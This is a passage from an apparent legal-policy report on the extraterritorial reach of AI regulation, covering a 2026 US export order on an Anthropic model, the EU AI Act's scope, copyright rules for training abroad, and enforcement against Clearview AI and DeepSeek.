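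No court ruled on the order. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers under the statute. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Dresser's case over the Soviet pipeline had ended similarly.

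The power can influence companies even though it is untested. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models and expressly barred mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily.

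### Foreign users and the American supplier

The doubts so far concern American law. Under international law, the order was much easier to defend than the rule on chip rentals because it went to an American company operating in the United States. Territory and nationality both supported jurisdiction, so the government did not have to base it on the origin of a technology or a threat from abroad. Foreign users had no new legal duty and faced no penalty; they only lost access to a service, which a state may generally withhold unless a treaty provides otherwise. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, but it would have a legal claim only if the United States had broken a treaty.

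Suppose a bank in Lisbon was using Fable 5 to check its payment software. The US government's letter to Anthropic would have cut off the bank's access that same Friday, and the government would not have needed to know that the bank existed. To order the bank itself to stop, the government would have needed a genuine connection to the bank's conduct in Portugal. It would also have had to find out whether the bank was obeying, and the bank would have needed to have US property or business that the government could threaten. Portugal could have told the bank to ignore such an order.

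Portugal would also have had little to seize. France could requisition compressors in 1982 because they were in France, but the weights of American frontier models typically stay on servers in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. If Anthropic kept a copy in a Frankfurt data center, Germany would have jurisdiction over that copy and could order the company to keep it running. Anthropic might then face contradictory orders from two governments, each with a good legal basis.

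This kind of control works only while the supplier keeps the product. A letter to a developer cannot bring back model weights that people have already downloaded, just as the penalties of 1982 could not bring back turbines that had already shipped. To stop a foreign company from running its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, Washington would have to address that company directly and would again have to find a genuine connection.

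The June order also harmed American users as much as foreign ones, which was one reason for the government to settle quickly. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could spare Americans, and officials might find it easier to issue.

### How other governments responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on June 14 that the cutoff showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Macron of France discussed with other leaders and AI executives how "trusted partners" abroad might get access to the most advanced models (Bloomberg Law, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's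 AI Models*, 2026).

These leaders asked for access or planned to need less of it, rather than denying US jurisdiction as the European Communities did in 1982. Their response suits a case in which jurisdiction was hard to deny.

Some Europeans thought the alarm was excessive. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost access too, which supports his view of the motive. But a European hospital or bank using the model would have lost it whatever the motive was.

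### Dependence on access that another state can revoke

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the order as proof of a risk that had until then been theoretical. It argues that advanced models are becoming part of national cyber defense, and that a state without its own developer has access to them only as a privilege, which the producing state can withdraw within days. A customer's usual precautions do not help much, because ordinary contracts are written for interruptions that the provider caused and can fix. Woodward and Rogoyski place the danger more in the future than the present, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failures, but they expect it to grow as the models become more capable.

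Woodward and Rogoyski's closest historical parallel is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, although most of its governments were American allies. Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a similar effort to duplicate American AI. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counts 135 government-funded projects for national AI in 46 countries. Many governments had these ambitions before June, so the order may have strengthened the trend but did not start it.

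The parallel with satellite navigation describes what governments want better than what they can afford. A navigation system stays useful for many years, whereas the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year, and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most states not to try to match the leaders, but to run models on domestic computers, share resources with neighbors, keep open-weight models in reserve and negotiate guarantees of access. Their advice to negotiate guarantees is hard to reconcile with their own account of Galileo, which Europe built because it never found American assurances fully credible. Lutnick can change his list of approved organizations at any time, which is a recent reason for the same doubt.

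An open-weight model avoids that problem, because no foreign official can switch off a copy on a state's own machines, but it may be a weaker substitute. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. But the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer of Fable 5 would have lost less than the comparison suggests.

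A government that downloads a model still depends on other states. China could stop its companies from publishing the next generation of weights, and to run models at scale the government needs advanced chips, most of which it can buy only under American export rules.

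## The EU AI Act and developers outside Europe

The US government could cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because the company was American. The EU lacks this power over most leading AI developers, which are based in the United States or China, but they want to sell in the EU. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, consists mostly of market-access conditions, which bind a foreign firm only if it sells into the EU or serves people there. One provision also covers companies that have never offered anything in the EU, if someone there uses their AI's output.

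### Whom the Act covers

Article 2(1) of the Act lists the seven groups it applies to, and the 2026 amendments did not change that list. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

| Limb | Who is covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
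| (a) | Providers, wherever they are based, that place a system or general-purpose AI model on the EU market or put a system into service there | An American company sells a chatbot in Germany |
| (b) | Deployers in the EU | A Dutch hospital uses a Canadian diagnostic system |
| (c) | Providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses their system's output in the EU | An Indian firm ranks job applicants for a French employer |
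| (d) | Importers and distributors | A Polish wholesaler imports AI cameras |
| (e) | Manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name | A Turkish company sells a talking doll |
| (f) | Authorized representatives of foreign providers | A Dublin firm acts for a Californian developer |
| (g) | Affected people in the EU | An applicant in Lyon whom an AI system rejected |

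Limb (a) covers most foreign developers. A company places a product on the market when it first makes the product available in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use there, whether by others or by itself. Recital 21, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the rules should apply to providers "in a non-discriminatory manner", wherever they are established. Otherwise a developer in Paris would bear costs that a competitor in San Francisco could avoid while selling to the same customers.

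Bartylla argues in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that limb (g) does not cover a foreign company merely because its system affects someone in Europe, though the wording could be read that way. The European Parliament's original version applied only where a provider had already placed the system on the EU market or put it into service there, and Bartylla finds no evidence that the legislators meant to change this when they reworded it.

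The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which are the uses that the American chip controls are mainly meant to prevent.

### When output counts as used in the EU

Limb (c) is meant to stop companies from evading the Act. Recital 22 describes an EU company that hires a foreign contractor for work involving a high-risk AI system (the Act's category for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit). The contractor receives data from the EU, runs the system abroad and sends back the result. Limbs (a) and (b) do not apply because nobody has sold or used the system in the EU, although its output may affect people there.

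Recital 22 is narrower than limb (c) of the article, because it refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while limb (c) covers any output used there. Bartylla traces the phrase to an article proposed by the Parliament, which negotiators turned into a recital. A recital can guide a court but does not bind it. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a provider usually has no view on where output goes. The intention would therefore have to be the user's, and users nearly always know when they are using something in the EU.

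Limb (c) refers only to AI systems, so it does not cover general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface, and a model provider's duties begin only when it places the model on the EU market. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Brazilian company, which uses it to run a translation service for customers in Brazil. If a customer uses a translation in Lisbon, limb (c) might cover the Brazilian company's service, but it would not impose the rules for general-purpose models on the American developer.

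The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) narrow limb (c) somewhat. They state that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the Act if its system is not on the EU market. For foreign deployers, the test is whether they themselves foresee that the output will be distributed and used in the EU. The guidelines concern only the Act's transparency duties and are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, points out that the guidelines don't explain how a provider could prove that a use was unforeseeable or unauthorized. Other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough.

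The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has a more precise test. Article 3(2) covers a company outside the EU if it processes data about people in the EU to offer them goods or services, or to monitor their behavior there. The company must be targeting these customers. A website that people in Spain can open is not enough, but prices in euros and delivery to Madrid may be. Limb (c) of the AI Act depends instead on where someone uses the output, which the provider may have had no part in deciding.

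Bartylla proposes to close much of this gap by borrowing from other EU laws. If another EU law already covers an activity and addresses similar risks, the output would count as used in the EU only when that law applies too. For many systems that process personal data, this would bring in the GDPR's targeting test. For a system that controls a physical place, such as the cooling in a server farm, the test would be where that place is. The affected person's location would matter only in the remaining cases, which include the transparency duties. This would make limb (c) much easier to predict, but Article 2 does not mention these tests, so companies cannot yet rely on them.

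### A chatbot, a job application and a video

An American company that sells a chatbot in Germany is a provider under limb (a), even if all its servers are in Virginia. It must design the chatbot so that users know they are dealing with AI, and mark generated text and images in a form that machines can detect. If the chatbot runs on the company's own general-purpose model, the Act treats the model as placed on the EU market too, so the company also needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A German bank that uses the chatbot to answer customers is a deployer under limb (b).

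Suppose a French retailer sends 2,000 job applications to a recruitment firm in Bangalore, whose AI system picks the best 50. Recital 22 describes this situation, and limb (c) covers the Indian firm. Bartylla's test is whether supplying the system directly to the retailer would have placed it on the EU market. It would have, so the Act applies to the firm even though the software stays in India.

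Applying the Act to the software's maker is harder to justify. Suppose a Singaporean company developed the system and sold it only in India. Limb (c) covers providers as well as deployers, so the company might have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements because of a French contract it knew nothing about. Bartylla considers this disproportionate, and therefore contrary to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, if the provider did everything reasonable to keep the system's output from being used in the EU, for example by building warnings into the system.

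The third case is a post made with AI in Brazil and shared in Spain. A private person who makes a fake video of a footballer for fun and posts it on social media has no duty to label it, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. An advertising agency in São Paulo that posts the same video to sell a soft drink in Brazil would have to label it as artificial, even if the agency has no Spanish customers, because the Commission's guidelines count posting a deepfake on the "globally accessible internet" as authorizing its distribution in the EU. If the agency had sent the video only to its Brazilian client and someone leaked it to Spain, the agency would have no such duty.

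A targeting test like the GDPR's would probably not cover the agency in either situation. The Commission's approach is hard to defend because almost everything public on the internet is accessible in the EU. If accessibility is enough, every professional who posts a deepfake anywhere must follow the EU's labeling rules, and any other country could demand a different label on the same grounds.

The maker of the video software must mark the videos in machine-readable form if it sells the software in the EU, even when the user is exempt from labeling them. If it sells only in Brazil, a video that happens to reach Spain should not by itself bring the maker under the Act, although European authorities could still treat the video as non-compliant.

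### A model used only inside a foreign laboratory

AI developers often use a model internally before they release it, or without ever releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Developers value such models because they can write code and help build their successors, and some researchers consider internal use risky for the same reason. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments on whether the Act covers internal use and calls the question open. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

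The Act may cover a Californian laboratory that has an office in Dublin. If staff there use an internal AI system, the laboratory has arguably put it into service for its own use in the EU under limb (a), and the staff's use may make the laboratory a deployer under limb (b). If the system runs only in California but the Dublin staff work with its research results, limb (c) may apply. Pistillo also considers whether any internal business use places a system on the market, but accepts that this reading stretches the phrase and leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

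Three provisions support the opposite view. The rules for general-purpose models apply only once a provider has placed the model on the market, and the Act's definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used only for scientific research and development.

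Pistillo replies to each. A laboratory gets little use from a bare model, so it connects the model to code, computing power and other tools, and the result is a system. Recital 97 treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once it is part of a system that the provider has put into service. Pistillo argues that on any other reading, the Act could cover internal systems built on weaker, specialized models and miss those built on the most capable ones. Pistillo also reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any use, internal or external.

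Pistillo interprets Article 2(6) using the EU's chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On this reading, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, but using a system to make the next commercial model more capable would not. Pistillo concedes that scale is an imperfect guide, since a project as large as the Large Hadron Collider is also pure science.

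Recital 97 also states that the Act's duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could easily invoke this for a model that does its bookkeeping, but would have more trouble with one that builds the products it sells.

Even if Pistillo is right on every point, the Act applies only to developers with some link to the EU, such as an office, an employee or a result used there. A laboratory that keeps its model, staff and results in California is outside the Act, however dangerous the model is. If it later sells a highly capable model in the EU, it must assess that model's systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development before release. The EU can therefore ask what happened inside a foreign laboratory, but only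 about models the laboratory sells in Europe.

### Representatives, fines and withdrawal

A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. According to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, the representative checks that the provider has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years, and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models are generally exempt. Providers outside the EU that make high-risk systems available on the EU market have a similar duty. A provider covered only by limb (c), because its system's output is used in the EU, has made nothing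 available there, so it does not seem to need a representative, and the authorities may have nobody in the EU to contact.

Fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts below, except for small and medium-sized companies. The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the dates shown, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

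| Rules | Date of application | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | August 2, 2026, but December 2, 2026 for marking by generative systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit | December 2, 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
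| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion for failing to tell users they were talking to a machine. A small company with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €300,000, because the lower amount applies to small companies. Basing the fine on worldwide turnover makes it large enough to matter to a global company, but it does not mean the EU regulates the company's sales elsewhere.

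The Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model in the EU or order its withdrawal from the market. A company with no offices or assets in Europe may leave a fine unpaid, as the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI has done, but it would have trouble selling openly to European businesses after a withdrawal order. A withdrawal order, like the American order of June 2026, could not recall open-weight copies already downloaded.

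Neither penalty works well against a company that only limb (c) covers. The Singaporean software maker has no product on the EU market to withdraw and perhaps no European property to seize. The EU has claimed jurisdiction to prescribe rules for the company but has little prospect of enforcing them.

### Copyright rules for training abroad

Developers train generative models on large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. EU law lets them copy such material for data mining if they have lawful access to it and the owner has not opted out, for instance through machine-readable instructions on a website. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. Under Recital 106, providers should meet this requirement wherever the training took place, so that none gains an advantage in the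 EU by following weaker rules elsewhere.

*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) discusses a company that trains a model in Japan, where the rules on data mining are looser, and then offers it in the EU. Copyright is territorial, so Japanese law governs the copying. If the company obeyed that law, a European novelist who had opted out of data mining would probably lose an infringement claim over the training. The dispute is whether the company has still broken the AI Act.

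Supporters of recital 106 see it as a condition of entering the market. The EU can require a toy to meet EU safety standards wherever it is made, and they argue that it can likewise require a model to meet EU copyright standards. Quintais objects that recitals help explain a law and cannot create duties of their own. The binding article requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not apply to copying in Japan. Quintais also rejects the argument that training is part of the later sale in Europe, since copyright law treats copying a work and supplying a trained model as separate acts.

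Other scholars have suggested a compromise: applying the EU rules when a company copies data from servers in the EU. That may be unworkable, because many websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world, and it can be impossible to tell which server supplied the data.

Quintais wrote the paper for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support from Meta and Google for the project. Both companies would benefit from its conclusion, but its argument about the text is strong. The problem is how the EU wrote the rule, not a limit on what the EU may do. If the legislators had made respect for opt-outs an express condition of selling a model, they would have been regulating access to the European market rather than copying in Japan.

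The comparison with toys has a weakness, however. A safety standard protects the child who plays with the toy, whereas a model trained on novels whose rights holders had opted out may work the same for its users as one trained without them. The EU would be regulating how the product was made. It has done this before, for instance in a 2023 law meant to keep out coffee and cocoa grown on recently deforested land, but such rules reach further into other countries' affairs than a safety standard does.

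A developer can usually comply with both American and European law. An American judge held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use and so needed no permission (Kochetkov 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*). American law may allow a company to ignore European opt-outs, but it does not require the company to do so, which means there is no true conflict under *Hartford Fire*.

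Enforcement would be difficult even if recital 106 were binding. Kochetkov points out that authors cannot inspect the training data and must rely on the provider's published summary. They could complain to the AI Office, which might lead to a fine, but a breach of the AI Act would not in itself entitle them to damages.

### Market entry as a ground of jurisdiction

Limb (a) has a firm basis in international law. A company that sells a product in the EU is acting there, so the territorial principle supports the rule. In Ruys and Ryngaert's view, the EU may also withhold access to its market, and a developer that dislikes the conditions can stay out. A fine goes further than withholding access, but here it punishes the company for something it did in the EU.

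This justification weakens as a rule extends beyond the product sold. If a single sale in France allowed the EU to regulate everything a company does, India, Brazil and Nigeria could claim the same power, and their rules might conflict. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem because its duties concern the system or model on the European market. Checking compliance may still require evidence from abroad. In a case about foreign subsidies, the Commission demanded emails that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, kept in China.

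Market entry cannot justify limb (c), because the companies it covers have not entered the market. The EU has to rely on the effects principle or show that part of the conduct took place on its territory. It can do either for the Indian recruitment firm, since a French employer ordered the work and applicants in France may be turned down for jobs because of it. The case is much weaker for the Singaporean software maker and the São Paulo agency, because any effect in the EU depends on other people's choices, and one unlabeled soft-drink video is unlikely to have a substantial effect.

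South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, relies on effects more openly than the EU AI Act does, expressly covering conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Slaughter and May notes that, like the EU's act, it imposes transparency duties and stricter rules for riskier uses. Foreign companies must appoint a local representative only if they exceed revenue or user thresholds, so a small developer with a few Korean customers has less to do than it would in the EU. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a large American company.

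### Worldwide compliance or a separate European version

The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies that adopt them worldwide, often because one strict version of a product costs less than several versions. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, accept that companies adapt but object to treating this as approval of European values. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has received more than €2.5 billion in fines under the GDPR, which is reason enough to comply. As with the American chip controls, a company can comply without accepting that the rule is lawful.

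Whether a company changes its product worldwide depends largely on which part of the product has to change. It can easily show only users in Europe a notice that a chatbot is a machine. Marking plain text is harder to confine to Europe, because the main technique, watermarking, slightly alters which words the model chooses. Slaughter and May reports that Anthropic introduced its text watermark worldwide and linked the decision to the AI Act. The law firm suspects that cost also played a part, since running a different version of a model in each region takes a lot of computing power.

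An American who asks Claude for a cover letter may get a slightly differently worded one because of a European law. The change angered many software developers. The situation resembles what Criddle objects to, since Americans never agreed to the rule, but the EU did not require Anthropic to apply it to them.

Companies can also respond by keeping products out of Europe. Slaughter and May expects some providers to delay or withhold features there, which would deprive Europeans of those features while users elsewhere got them without the rule's protection. Brazil has proposed a law similar to the EU's, but Britain, China and the US federal government have chosen lighter rules. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, but it could limit the watermark to Europe without breaking the Act if running a separate European version becomes cheap enough.

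## Clearview AI, DeepSeek and the limits of enforcement

The EU's fines and withdrawal orders work best on companies with business or assets in Europe. Regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, almost €100 million but collected nothing. The company says it has no customers in Europe, and regulators have found no offices or assets there to seize. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did have European users, but it told Italy's privacy regulator that European law did not apply to it. In both cases, regulators had a reasonable claim to regulate the company but little power to enforce their decisions.

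### Six penalties against Clearview

Clearview's software copies photos of faces from public websites and social media, converts each face into a set of numbers, and stores the numbers with a link to the source. A police officer can upload a photo of a stranger and get back similar faces, along with the pages where they appeared. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

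Five national regulators decided that Clearview met the GDPR's test for monitoring people's behavior and had no legal basis for collecting the photos. Britain kept that test after leaving the EU.

| Regulator | Date | Amount | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 10, 2022 | €20 million | No |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | No, under appeal |
| Greece | July 13, 2022 | €20 million | No |
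| France | October 17, 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France, for disobeying its first decision | April 13, 2023 | €5.2 million | No |
| Netherlands | May 16, 2024 | €30.5 million | No |

The EU penalties add up to €95.7 million. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon, found that Clearview had paid none of them by April 2025. When noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company that October, it said Clearview was still ignoring the EU decisions and had not challenged them in court.

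The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data about their countries' residents, and most told it to delete the data it had. France imposed its second penalty because the company sent no proof of compliance within two months, according to *Facial recognition* (2023) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The Dutch regulator threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

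Even a cooperative company would have trouble following an order to delete the data of one country's residents, because a photo does not show where someone lives. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said this made it impossible to delete French residents' data. But the company has told Hamburg's regulator that it deleted certain data, so it can apparently act on at least some individual requests.

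Some regulators could not deliver their decisions to Clearview. Solomon reports that Greece sent its notice through the Greek consulate in New York, but nobody from the company collected it. Italy had a similar experience, and its state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had never expected Clearview to pay and had chosen a large fine to "name and shame" the company.

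American law has had more effect on Clearview than European regulators have. In 2022 the company settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Illinois had a court that could bind the company, and the European regulators did not.

### The British case on jurisdiction

Clearview did challenge the British decision, and in 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against British regulators, ruled that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, but held that data protection law did not cover it because the company's clients were foreign police and security agencies.

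The Upper Tribunal reversed that result on October 6, 2025. According to its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges interpreted the law's reach broadly. They held that automatically collecting and sorting data that could later be used to profile people can count as monitoring, even if no person watches them. The law also covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by someone else, such as a police force that searches its database.

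Clearview had also relied on comity, arguing that its work was closely tied to the functions of foreign governments and that regulating it would interfere with those functions. The tribunal held that the GDPR's exclusion covers activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, and does not extend to a private company merely because of who its clients are. According to Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the campaign group Privacy International in the case, the tribunal also refused to let Clearview rely on state immunity.

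The tribunal then let Clearview take the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it on October 19–21, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains that the three grounds of appeal require the judges to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whether its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International argues that the appeal fails if Clearview itself monitors people, because the company does not claim immunity for its own activities. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview denies monitoring behavior and warns that a deletion order could end its business.

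If the Commissioner wins, the case will return to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet decided whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified. The Commissioner would then have to collect the money from a company in New York, a problem EU regulators already have.

### Why American courts do not collect European fines

Courts often enforce foreign judgments that order one private party to pay another, but they usually do not enforce a foreign state's fines or taxes. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the American rule in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

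The US Supreme Court said in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that whether a law is penal depends on whether it punishes a wrong against the public or compensates an injured person. A GDPR fine is clearly penal, because it is meant to punish and the money goes to the state. The uniform law on foreign money judgments that most American states have adopted also does not cover fines and penalties.

One reason for the rule is that collecting a fine exercises the foreign state's public power, which ends at its border. Another, which Judge Learned Hand gave in a 1929 tax case, is that if courts enforced some foreign public laws, they would have to decide which ones were acceptable, and each refusal could offend another government. An American judge asked to collect the Greek fine might next be asked to collect a Russian fine from an American newspaper.

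States can agree to collect one another's penalties, as EU members do for many financial penalties under a 2005 EU law. But no such agreement covers privacy fines between the EU and the United States, and the 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters. Solomon cites a 2021 study for the EDPB that warned of this problem and proposed agreements with regulators outside the EU.

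Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, was more hopeful in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*, he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially, and he thought an American judge might then order the company to cooperate. Proper notice would remove one of Clearview's excuses, but it would not make the Italian fine enforceable in American courts.

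Private lawsuits avoid the rule against enforcing foreign penalties. If people in the Netherlands won damages from Clearview in a Dutch court, they could ask a New York court to enforce the judgment as a private debt. The New York court would still consider whether the Dutch court had jurisdiction over a company with no Dutch office or customers, and it might well refuse.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

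In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On January 28 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

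DeepSeek's legal position was weaker than Clearview's. Italians had been able to download the app from their national app stores, which is good evidence that the company was offering them a service. DeepSeek also stated in its privacy notice that it stored data in China.

The order had limited effect. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, which stopped most new users from installing it. But people who already had the app could still open it, and at least at first many could also use the website. Scorza told a conference in April 2025 that the Garante could do little more once the company had denied that the GDPR bound it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

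DeepSeek later cooperated with another Italian authority. In June 2025 the competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The company offered to improve its warnings, and the authority closed the case in January 2026 without a fine. That settlement did not resolve the Garante's complaint about personal data, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that DeepSeek did not operate in Italy.

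DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's privacy regulator. In February 2025 it appointed a local agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads while the regulator investigated. It resumed downloads in April after changing its privacy policy. South Korea had no more power to enter DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou than Italy did. The company may have valued the Korean market more than the Italian one, or found the Korean regulator's demands easier to meet.

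### What regulators can use instead

The strongest substitute for a foreign court's help is property the company holds in the regulator's own country. The state can seize a bank balance or a building there without asking another government, and a company with a large local business also has a reason to settle, as Seagate did in the United States. Collection can still be slow. Ireland's regulator supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Because an Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, the regulator has received barely €20 million of the approximately €4.5 billion it has imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

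A company with a local presence can also challenge a fine and win. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a Rome court annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI in March 2026. Unpaid fines in Dublin and Rome are therefore weak evidence of whether states can enforce their law against companies with local assets, which can dispute what they owe but cannot easily ignore the final ruling.

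A regulator can exclude a company from its market even if the company has no property there, but the threat works only if the company wants to do business there. It worked for Italy in 2023, when OpenAI cut off Italian users of ChatGPT after an order from the Garante and restored the service about a month later with new privacy controls. Clearview had no European sales to lose, so the Dutch regulator warned Dutch organizations that they could face heavy fines for using Clearview's service. Sweden had already fined its own police authority 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for doing so. A regulator can enforce that kind of rule entirely within its own country, but the rule protects residents only from searches by local users, and their photos remain in the database.

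Orders to intermediaries work when a foreign company depends on a business that the regulator has legal authority over and that the company cannot easily replace. An app store can remove an app, a hosting company can take down a site, and an internet provider can block its address. A bank can stop payments, and a supplier can withhold chips or computing power. Users can get around an Italian internet provider's block with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Clearview can avoid most of these measures because its main customers and suppliers are American.

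In June 2025, after DeepSeek declined to voluntarily remove its app from the German app stores, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. This was a notice rather than an order, so the two companies had to review the complaint and decide for themselves. Platforms also matter for enforcement against small developers, many of whom can hide or change names but still need a way to find customers. When the EU's ban on apps that create fake nude images took effect in December 2026, the European Commission was already asking Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reached users through their platforms, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

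A compulsory local representative gives the regulator somebody to contact. This helps when a company intends to comply, but the requirement is nearly useless otherwise, because the company can refuse to appoint anyone. The GDPR required Clearview to have a representative in the EU. Italy ordered it to name one (EDPB, *Facial recognition*, 2022), but the Dutch regulator found in 2024 that it still had not. A representative is also no substitute for local assets, since the English High Court held in 2021 that a GDPR representative is not liable for the foreign company's own violations. The AI Act's representatives have similar limits, though they must report suspected violations.

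Action against executives is the least reliable substitute, but it can be very effective. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, after his plane landed near Paris. The following month Telegram said it would give authorities that made valid legal requests the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. Noyb hopes to put similar pressure on Clearview through its complaint, which relies on an Austrian provision that makes some privacy violations crimes. This would let prosecutors pursue managers personally and use EU-wide criminal procedures. The Dutch regulator has also investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable.

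For this to work, prosecutors need a criminal offence or another basis for personal liability, evidence about what the individual did, and a suspect who travels. An executive who stays in New York is probably safe, because the United States normally extradites people only for conduct that is also a serious crime under American law. If Austria arrests an American executive over software that is legal in New York, it also risks other governments claiming the same power over European executives.

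### Open-weight models

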